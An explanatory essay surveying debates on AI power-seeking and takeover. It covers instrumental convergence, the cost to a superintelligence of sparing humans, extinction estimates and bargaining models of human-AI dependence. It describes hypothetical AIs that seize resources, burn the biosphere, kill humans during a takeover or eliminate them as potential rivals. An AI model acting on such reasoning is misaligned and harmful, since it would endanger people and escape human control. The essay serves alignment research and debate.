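*If Anyone Builds It* holds that matter and energy are useful for almost every goal. The philosopher Gallow offers a counterexample in *Instrumental Convergence?*. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

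To find out how much agents with different goals have in common, Gallow imagines an AI with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. If it has only two acts to choose between, it is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, it tends to favour acts with more predictable results, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that leave it more choices later.

The bias towards more choices comes closest to a bias towards resources. Suppose the AI can have one of ten prizes, offered one per day, and knows in advance what they are. On the first day, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it prefers a later prize and waits. But wanting more choices is different from wanting safety or wealth. If surviving a round of Russian roulette gave the AI another choice, it would be more likely to play than to take a safe option that left it no further choices.

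A commenter objected that in a realistic world, where technology and resources give an agent more control over the future, most agents with random goals would gather them early. Gallow answered that more plans involve gathering them early, but those plans also leave more to chance, and it is hard to say which bias would be stronger. The commenter replied that Gallow's result compares individual plans, when the question is whether the best plan is likely to include improving technology.

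Gallow's argument weakens the claim about "almost any goal" more than it weakens the five premises. The premises never applied to the milk robot, because it has no insatiable goal. For an AI whose goal is ever more of something physical, extra energy is plainly useful, and the remaining question is what the AI must give up to get it. How many AIs would have such goals depends on how people train them. We cannot find that number by assuming that desires are drawn at random, and Gallow grants that assumption only for the sake of argument.

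Counting options can also mislead. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that among all the ways of shuffling rewards between possible outcomes, more favour a choice that keeps many options open than one that keeps few. Being switched off leaves an agent only one state, so most shuffles count against it. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. If they really would, developers have an easy way to keep them harmless. But a sensible agent might notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, and then its choice would depend on how it values its options, which the theorem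 doesn't establish.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the agent's options in every direction, as a large stock of energy or money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

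Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a one in two chance instead of one in three. Predicting the agent's choice therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

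This difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would want that power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying to get it. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to get all of it. The prediction that an AI will take what humans live on is therefore most credible for an AI that could overpower everyone else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar result, since the AI in their model trades with humans as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force.

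Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, they all have complete power over the pizza. Matter and energy are different, because fuel that one party burns is no longer available to another.

### What taking the resources would do to people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes several ways an indifferent AI could kill people while pursuing other goals. It might burn the Earth's living things for fuel, or enclose the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave the Earth to freeze.

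He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day. His paper with Benson-Tilsen gives matching figures of about 100 million joules per square metre of land from biomass and 10 million joules a day from sunlight. A rough calculation gives a ratio of about seven, which is close enough to ten for an estimate from memory. The world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 million joules per kilogram, their energy averages about 110 million joules per square metre over the world's 150 trillion square metres of land. Sunlight at ground level averages a little under 200 watts per square metre, or about 16 million joules a day.

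However, that makes the energy in the whole biosphere equal to only a week or so of sunshine, before subtracting the energy needed to cut and dry it. Solar panels that captured a fifth of the light falling on the same land would take less than two months to produce more energy than the burning would. Soares thinks the one-off boost could still matter to an AI in a hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. But an AI that planned to stay on Earth for years would have more reason to want the land than the trees, and taking the land would still harm farmers, whose crops need the same light.

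In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that rapid industrialization is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate with their by-products and incidentally kill a great many people. This could happen even if the AI wanted nothing that humans use, as long as it didn't bother to keep the planet habitable. The scarce resource would be the atmosphere, where the AI would dump its waste. Christiano nonetheless thinks that pure indifference is a less likely cause of human extinction than a war between AIs, violence during a takeover, or an AI that cares about more than resources.

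Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI could have reason to strip the Earth even though there is far more energy elsewhere. They are answering an objection they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that the AI could mine the asteroids and strip the Earth as well, provided that stripping the Earth yields more resources than it uses. Similarly, chimpanzees are endangered because people want the forests where they live, even though many people care about chimpanzees and humans have plenty of other land.

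Whether the Earth's resources would be worth the effort of taking depends on when the AI does it. A machine that is cutting down forests cannot mine asteroids at the same time, and in the model a "cheap lunch" may use only resources that the AI's other plans leave idle. Early on, an AI would have few idle machines, but the Earth would be its easiest source of materials. Later, with a fleet in space, it would need the Earth less but have more idle machines. It might then give up very little by sparing humans, but an AI that gave them no weight would have no reason to give up even that.

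### Would humans count for nothing?

Thorstad mainly objects to the premise that the AI gives humans no weight. He says it is no surprise that an AI that cares nothing for humans would treat them badly, just as he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The theorems would be alarming if they showed that an AI with values like these would still ruin humanity.

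He notes that somebody has to choose the weight on the human region in the Bit Universe, and suggests that designers could make it large. The AI would then move resources into the region, which he thinks is not obviously bad. But the last row of the table shows that an AI that gave the region a large weight and valued only 1s would destroy the pattern the humans wanted. Soares similarly suggests that an AI that cared about something like humans might replace real humans with an improved copy, just as people who set out to preserve a wilderness might change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering.

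Thorstad's better proposal is for the AI to estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by that probability. In the example with a weight of zero, burning the human region is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 2. If the AI puts the probability at 0.1 for burning the region and 1 for leaving it alone, the values become 0.4 and 2, so it leaves the region alone. A large enough value could still outweigh the penalty. If burning the region were worth 40, its adjusted value would be 4, which is still more than 2. Thorstad therefore also suggests telling the AI to ignore any act whose probability falls below a set threshold.

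These rules would work in the model, where a designer can write the AI's goals directly, but developers of modern systems cannot do that. Soares believes that getting a superintelligence to care about humans even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Thorstad answers that people who expect an AI to lack moral motivation have to argue for that claim, and notes that existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. An AI could make those judgements correctly without acting on them, so its ability to make them is only modest evidence about its motives.

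Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not claim to have proved that AIs will give humans no weight. They conclude that developers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them goals that include what humans value. Thorstad could accept that advice, but he and Soares disagree about how difficult it would be to follow. No theorem about an AI with fixed goals can settle that disagreement.

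## What it would cost an AI to spare humans

How much an AI would have to care about humans to spare them depends on how much it would have to give up to do so. Some scientists think it would give up almost nothing, because nearly all the matter and energy in the universe is far from Earth. They expect a powerful AI to collect it there and leave us where we are.

### The argument from the abundance of space

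Tipler (2015) argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* that humans and AIs have nothing to fight over. Humans can live only in "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet", while machines that need no air could expand through the whole universe. He expects them to leave the Earth for good. He compares this to almost all of our ancestors leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back.

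In 1904, British officials moved Maasai herders off grazing land in the Rift Valley to make room for European settlers, whose distant ancestors had left Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. The British Empire had plenty of other land, but this land was good and the Maasai could not keep the settlers out. Tipler suggests that AIs might take the Moon or Mars apart, but doesn't explain why they would treat the Earth differently.

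The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber similarly expects AIs to "march out to where the resources are" and colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years, according to Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017). In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he said that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and the rest escapes, but that "it's not going to stay like that."

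The argument has a problem, because an AI would need a Dyson sphere to catch the sunlight that escapes into space. Part of that sphere would block the Earth's sunlight unless the AI gave up the small share that reaches the Earth.

### The price of the Earth's sunlight

We can work out how small that share is. Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun and as wide as the Earth's orbit. All the Sun's light passes through it, and the Earth blocks a disc of it as wide as the planet. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, then:

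Earth's share = π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he would need some reason to do it besides being rich. Yudkowsky allows that Arnault might spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but says this depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

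It wouldn't help if Arnault spent his money at random, either. He would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases of $77, and there are many more than 2.2 billion ways to spend $77, so your chance of getting any of it would be poor. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with a pile of 41 stones, which you almost certainly don't keep in your house even though it would cost almost nothing.

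Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also take some engineering. Collectors closer to the Sun would have to orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap between them would not naturally stay in line with the planet. The collectors would give off heat, which could overheat the Earth unless the AI directed it elsewhere.

People could survive on much less than the Earth's full share of sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps might take a hundred times as much energy or more, because plants turn so little light into food, but that would still be a tiny fraction of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth.

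Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument that the size of the Solar System is enough to keep us safe. He also asks why anyone who expects an AI to care about humans would need the Solar System to be large. Its size matters because it affects how much the AI would have to care. Only an AI that cared a great deal about humans would keep them alive if that took half of everything it could get, but an AI that hardly cares about them might do it if it takes less than a billionth.

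### The price of a month's delay

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. His figure is a share of everything an AI could ever obtain, including the resources of other galaxies, whereas Yudkowsky's is a share of the light from one star. If an AI collected the light of 100 billion stars like the Sun, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, the Earth's sunlight would make up less than one part in a hundred billion billion of the total.

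Sparing humans would mainly slow down an AI with such ambitions. It would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock into space probes. Humans would be in the way, since they farm about a third of the land and would take up about 4% of it even if all eight billion lived as densely as the people of Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre. To keep the planet habitable for them, the AI would also have to limit its pollution and waste heat, so it would build more slowly. Christiano guesses that the delay would be more like a month than a year.

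A delay would cost the AI some of the galaxies that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach. On standard figures for that expansion, a probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light years away. A probe that left a year later would miss out on the first light year of the journey, so its limit would be one light year closer. The radius of the reachable region therefore shrinks by about one part in 16.5 billion a year. Its volume shrinks three times as fast, because volume depends on the cube of the radius:

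loss per year ≈ 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 parts in ten billion

loss per month ≈ 1.5 parts in a hundred billion

If galaxies are spread evenly through space, the AI would lose about one in every 66 billion reachable galaxies by waiting a month, which falls within Christiano's range. By waiting a year, it would lose about one in 5.5 billion, still less than a billionth.

An AI that never left the Solar System would lose more from leaving a permanent gap for sunlight to reach the Earth than from a month's delay. The Sun has about five billion years left before it swells into a red giant, so a month's delay would waste only about 1.7 parts in a hundred billion of the light still to come. The gap would waste about 27 times as much. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore the relevant one for an AI that stays in the Solar System, and Christiano's for an AI that wants to expand as far as it can.

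### How much care would be enough

Suppose we measure an AI's care for humans by the largest share of its resources it would give up to keep them alive, and call this its weight on human survival. It then follows a simple rule:

The AI spares humans if its weight on their survival is greater than the cost of sparing them.

The table applies the rule to AIs with a small positive weight, since an indifferent AI would give up nothing to spare humans. The last two rows cover an impatient AI and an AI with a rival.

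| The AI's situation | Cost of sparing humans | Weight of a millionth | Weight of a billionth | Weight of a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the reachable universe; loses a day | 5 in ten trillion | spares | spares | spares |
| Wants the reachable universe; loses a month | 1.5 in a hundred billion | spares | spares | does not |
| Stays in the Solar System; leaves a gap for sunlight | 4.5 in ten billion | spares | spares | does not |
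| Values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait; loses a month | 8 in ten thousand | does not | does not | does not |
| Has an equal rival; loses two days | 2 in a hundred | does not | does not | does not |

Christiano thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to transform the world extremely fast, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, should expect the delay in the first row to be hours or days instead of a month. Oddly, if they are right about the speed, an AI would lose even less by sparing humans.

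Impatience has a much larger effect than distance. An AI that values a result 1% less for each year it has to wait loses about 1/1,200 of the total value of its future by starting a month late, even if it misses hardly any galaxies. People who save for retirement often discount the future more steeply than that. The AI would lose less than a billionth from a month's delay only if its discount rate were below about one part in 80 million a year.

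However, the AI might have quicker ways to keep people alive than preserving the whole planet. Christiano suggests that it might move people into cramped shelters for a while, or freeze them and revive them later. An AI in a hurry might be willing to do this even if it would not leave Earth intact. But some people might not count such measures as survival. Soares says that most people he meets would count it as death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran a stored copy of their brain.

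An AI with a rival loses more by delaying, because it can lose resources to the other side as well as to the expansion of the universe. Suppose two AIs have the same number of factories, each side's factories double every month, and they will eventually divide everything in proportion to what they have built. If one of them pauses for two days to protect humans, it ends up with about 48.8% instead of 50%, a loss of more than 2% of what it would have had. If it pauses for a month, it ends up with a third instead of a half. That loss is billions of times larger than what a patient AI without a rival would lose over the same month. If the AIs went to war and the winner took everything, even a few hours' delay might matter.

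Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the last row of the table would seldom apply, and even slight care for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them. Soares therefore also has to argue that the AI would not care even that much.

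Sparing humans might also be risky for an AI, because they could build another superintelligence to compete with it. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. Christiano accepts that this could be true of a fairly weak AI, but expects a very powerful one to be able to protect itself with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion argued that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' own needs. If each person's guards used 100 watts in total, guarding everyone would take another 800 gigawatts. An AI that had already started to enclose the Sun could probably supply that, but in the weeks after a takeover it might have neither the power nor the guards.

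### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI would care about humans the tiny amount needed to spare them. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100. He argues that most societies would willingly spend far more than that on many goals, including protecting the environment, helping aliens and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He also estimates that humanity would give up more than a millionth of its resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. Humans are the only advanced minds we have observed, and they care about weaker creatures far more than the minimum an AI would need. One example is not much evidence, but he thinks it makes it hard to defend near-certainty that an AI would care too little to spare humans.

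He also expects an AI's values to be messy. If they have many unrelated parts, at least one is more likely to favour humans. If an AI had a thousand unrelated values, each with a one in a thousand chance of including some care for humans, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. If that value controlled even a thousandth of the AI's resources, that share would be many times what human survival requires. The argument is weaker if the values all come from the same training and tend to go wrong together, and Christiano acknowledges that it depends on how closely they are related.

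Yudkowsky has replied that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for instance, and they understood other people partly by imagining themselves in their place. Since an AI would have a different history, he thinks it would have almost no chance of ending up kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same accidents. If about ten of them each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and an AI's history could contain others. Developers train AIs to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well, which seems at least as likely to produce some kindness as any of the accidents Yudkowsky lists.

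The reply that Christiano finds most persuasive is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, and largely stopped before they could work out when kindness did not benefit them. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. If kindness lowered an AI's score on its training tasks, enough training would eventually remove it. Christiano doubts that a very small amount of kindness would lower the score noticeably, but he agrees that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would remove it.

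Sparing humans would take an AI almost the same resources as killing them, so a slight dislike of humans could lead it to kill them as easily as slight care could lead it to spare them. Christiano includes such dislikes among the reasons an AI might kill people, so in arguing that an AI might care slightly about humans, he is not predicting that they would be safe.

### Caring about the right thing

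Soares accepts much of the arithmetic. He agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing humans' wishes in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that an AI would do this in the right way, because there are many ways to care about what weaker beings want, and he thinks most of them would not give humans a life they would recognise as good.

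Soares imagines an AI that satisfies people's preferences by granting their wishes. Only the most careful people might manage to use that power without ruining themselves. The AI would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's wishes includes letting the baby grow up. Soares expects that a superintelligence could work out what humans would say about such cases, but he worries that it would have no reason to adopt their answers.

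An AI might also find something it liked better than humans that needed no more resources. Suppose it sets aside a billionth of its resources for beings that laugh, and values a person and a simple laughing program equally. If a person needs 100 watts and a program needs one, the AI can run a hundred programs on the power that one person needs. It would use the whole billionth for programs and leave nothing for humans. Its decision rule would therefore give no weight to human survival, even though it gave a weight of one billionth to beings that laugh.

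Schmidhuber once proposed a goal with this flaw. He suggested that an AI's only goal should be to find simple explanations for what it observes, and he expected it to value humans because they produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, also from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Yudkowsky's objection at a conference in 2009. The AI could build machines that turn a short code into a long, apparently random series of numbers and then reveal the code. Each time, the AI would get a complicated observation with a simple explanation. It could do this thousands or millions of times more often than humans could give it a new theory or painting.

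Christiano means care for the particular beings who already exist, which a substitute would not satisfy. People who love their dog do not want to exchange it for one that is cheaper to feed. He also thinks Soares makes kindness sound harder than it is. If ordinary people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. They would not need a perfect theory of what the creatures wanted to avoid killing them, and they could always leave the creatures alone.

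Soares is not sure that humans are kind in that way. If he could pay $5 to give all the fish in the sea what they want, he might do it, but he would rather spend the $5 helping them develop into beings who understand friendship. He suspects that humans who met a young alien civilization would teach it their own values instead of fulfilling its wishes. An AI that cared about humans might treat them the same way.

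The exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI with values nobody intended would keep existing humans and alter them to suit its tastes, instead of killing them. Christiano's case that an AI would likely care about humans at least a little seems stronger, because it is hard to be nearly certain that a mind trained on so much human writing will place no value at all on human survival. But Soares shows that an AI that cares a little about something to do with humans might still not give them a life they would want.

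### Estimates of how many people would die

Several people in this debate have estimated the danger, although none of them claims to have calculated it. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thinks even a 10% chance would be unacceptable, so his concern about AI does not depend on the exact figure. Soares expects an AI takeover to kill everyone, apart from exotic possibilities such as an AI that stores people's brains and sells them to aliens. He was not sure that he would put his confidence above 90%.

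In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took control would kill more than 99% of people. If it did, he gave a two in three chance that it would kill everyone, which made the overall probability of extinction about one in three. When another participant asked why the 50% figure was so high, he lowered it to about a third. He later edited his original comment to give a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die and a 40% chance that more than half would.

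He does not count people as killed if the AI freezes their brains and later revives them, or if it lets them live out a normal lifespan but ends human civilization afterwards. His estimates are therefore lower than they would be under Soares's stricter definition of survival. They also depend partly on speculative reasons for an AI to cooperate, such as possible rewards from distant civilizations for sparing humans. The large revisions show how little evidence constrains such estimates.

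More recently, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, put the chance that a misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction at about 5%, assuming that AI transforms the economy this century. Greenblatt's 20% assumes an AI takeover, while Barnett's figure also covers futures without one. If the chance of a takeover were one in four, Barnett's 5% would mean a 20% chance of extinction after a takeover. Barnett favours developing AI quickly, and he is optimistic mainly because he expects AIs to find that they lose less by negotiating with humans than by fighting them.

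## Whether trade, dependence or law would protect humans

An AI that did not care about humans might still keep them alive if it gained more from them than it could get by taking the resources they live on. It might want to trade with them, depend on their work, or have reason to obey laws that protect their property. These arguments are easiest to defend while people can still do something that machines cannot, and harder to defend if an AI does every kind of work better than any human.

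### Comparative advantage

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours, Freedonia can swap 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries then have what they wanted, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

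Both countries gain from the trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than it would by making the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time. Economists call what a producer gives up by making something its opportunity cost. Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs because its opportunity cost is lower, even though it makes them more slowly than Freedonia.

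The law compares trading with not trading, but not with taking Sylvania's land. Suppose the land that feeds Sylvania's workers for 45 hours could feed the same number of Freedonians. In 45 hours, those Freedonians could make everything Freedonia wants and have 19 hours left over. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, while conquest gives it 45, minus whatever Freedonia loses in the conquest. Yudkowsky points out that the usual arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist, so it leaves out whether a worker is worth the land that keeps the worker alive. He notes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

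He makes the same point about buying the Earth's sunlight from a superintelligence, which he compares to selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, but he still wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Humans would have to use the sunlight to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make itself with the same sunlight.

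### What happened to horses

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, because they had no more valuable use for their time. Suppose a horse did $3 worth of haulage a day and cost $2 a day to keep. If trucks then cut the price of the same haulage to $1, the owner would lose $1 a day by keeping the horse.

The economics writer Noah Smith discusses horses in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted with clarifications in 2026. He says that horses needed stables in cities and people to look after them, and that the land and the people had become more valuable in other uses. Food was not the main problem, because calories were getting cheaper. Cheap food might likewise fail to save humans if something else they needed became too expensive.

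*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the related objection that the law of comparative advantage implies some human work will keep some value, but doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. The law is consistent with wages too low to live on.

### Smith's case for human jobs

Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs if something limited the amount of AI without limiting the number of people. Computing power might be such a limit, because every use of an AI requires some of it, while human brains work without it.

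In his example, a unit of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus the value of whatever the doctor does instead. The doctor therefore keeps the job unless the doctor's other work would be worth more than $1,200.

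Smith argues that adding more computers would not change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable things for them to do. His one exception is a world where people could turn energy into more computing power without running short of anything else. It might then be profitable to starve humans and make more AI. For example, suppose a human body needs 100 watts and a computer could do the same person's job on 20. As long as chips are scarce, having the person do the job frees a computer for more valuable work. Once energy is the only limit, the person's 100 watts could run five computers, each doing as much work as the person.

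Smith doubts that energy will become the only limit. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and he expects governments to restrict AI's energy use before they let people starve. Both reasons are weaker if humans don't control the economy. An AI with its own robots might build the factories itself, and governments can tax or restrict an AI only while they have power over it. Smith's argument assumes that humans own the AI, and one of his worries is that AIs may come to own their means of production.

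The data centres that run AI already compete with other users for electricity and land. For now, people drive this competition, since companies build data centres to sell services to other people and the AIs are not buying electricity for their own purposes. But a market can deprive people of things they need even without AI. Smith's example is the Colorado River, where farming companies use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He now reads his essay as an argument for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

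### A model of dependence

Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to examine these hopes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Biologists call a relationship between two species mutualism if both do better than they would without each other. Mohseni asks when humans and a far more capable AI could have such a relationship.

The two sides divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. The humans' payoff is:

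humans' payoff = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

Here *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* is 1 and humans have all the resources, so their baseline payoff is about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, so humans can reach the same payoff with a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, for example, they need a tenth.

The AI's output depends on its capability, κ, and its independence, θ:

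AI's output = κ × (1 − *x*) if humans get enough to keep working
AI's output = κ × θ × (1 − *x*) if they do not

"Enough to keep working" means a share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI uses. An AI with an independence of 0 produces nothing without them, and one with an independence of 1 loses nothing when they collapse. The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives to humans:

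AI's utility = (1 − α) × AI's output + α × humans' payoff

This formula has the same form as the earlier one with the weight *k*, with *k* equal to α / (1 − α). An AI with an alignment of 0 is indifferent to the humans' payoff, and an AI with an alignment of 1 cares only about that payoff.

The last factor is the disagreement point, which is what each side would have if bargaining failed. The AI would have what it can produce alone. Humans would have only part of what they had before AI, because the AI might damage what they had or outbid them for land and energy. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, so humans might willingly accept a deal that leaves them somewhat poorer than before AI if refusing could leave them much poorer.

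### When exchange is enough

Suppose the AI is indifferent, so it gives humans resources only as payment. If it pays them a share *x*, it produces κ × (1 − *x*). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κ × θ. Paying is better for the AI only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than the share they need. A bargain can therefore benefit both sides only if:

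share humans need < 1 − θ

The share of resources that keeps humans working must also be below 1 − θ. The table assumes that humans need a tenth of all resources to match their pre-AI payoff and a twentieth to keep working.

| AI's independence | Most the AI would pay | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because capability multiplies what the AI gets with humans and what it gets alone by the same factor. An AI that became a thousand times more capable but would still lose half its output without humans would have as much reason to pay them as before. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and power, still requires people.

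Even an AI that depends on humans might offer them little. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it offers only what keeps humans working, or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is better for them. With the numbers in the table, the share that keeps them working gives them a payoff of 0.39. If failed bargaining would halve their pre-AI payoff of 0.63, leaving them with 0.32, they accept the 0.39. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. An exchange that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but only 37% left humans better off if the AI did not care about them. These percentages reflect the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

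Competition helps whichever side has fewer competitors. If several AIs compete for human help, humans may get more for it, but never more than 1 − θ. If several groups of people can supply the same help, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the chips and supply chains that the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, they stay above their baseline until its independence passes about 0.92. The other 95% need the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. That seems a fair assumption about people whom an AI could easily replace with each other.

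Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria have lived inside larger cells and supplied them with energy for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job that they had performed. Pets and farm animals survive under human control, but people who hope for a partnership with AI presumably do not want AI to control them in the same way.

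### How much care would have to replace dependence

Once the AI is fully independent, every unit of resources it leaves to humans lowers its output. It will leave them the share they need only if it cares enough about them to accept that loss. Giving up the share costs the AI κ × needed share in output and provides humans with a payoff of 0.63. Comparing the two gives a lower bound on the alignment that humans need it to have:

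α ≥ (κ × needed share) / (κ × needed share + 0.63)

The bound holds however the two sides bargain. The table gives it for several cases.

| AI's capability | Share humans need | Lower bound on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000016 |

If humans keep needing a tenth of all resources while the AI becomes a hundred times more capable, the bound rises from 0.61 to 0.99. If their productivity also rises a hundredfold, they need only a thousandth of all resources and the bound stays at 0.61. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, the required alignment is higher than the bound, at 0.73 in the first row.

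Mohseni warns that these figures depend on the choice of units. If we counted the AI's output in tens instead of ones, its capability in the first row would be 1 and the bound would be 0.14, although the AI would be the same. The 0.61 figure is therefore not a target for engineers. In any units, the requirement approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than humans' need for them shrinks.

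The last row of the table helps to reconcile the model with Christiano's view that very slight care would be enough. Christiano thinks that sparing humans would take a billionth of the AI's resources or less, and the model also requires very little alignment when the share is that small. But if the AI's capability rose to a billion, the bound would return to 0.61. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an AI that can do a billion times more with its resources would also value them a billion times more relative to human survival. Mohseni assumes that it would if its goals are insatiable. With that assumption, 42% of the 16,384 cases required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with none without it.

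Mohseni also doubts that technology could shrink human needs indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy. That is true, but the AI's total resources could grow if it expanded into the galaxy, and farmland that takes up a large share of the Earth would then be a negligible share of the total. The model is therefore most worrying while the AI is still on Earth, or if it never leaves.

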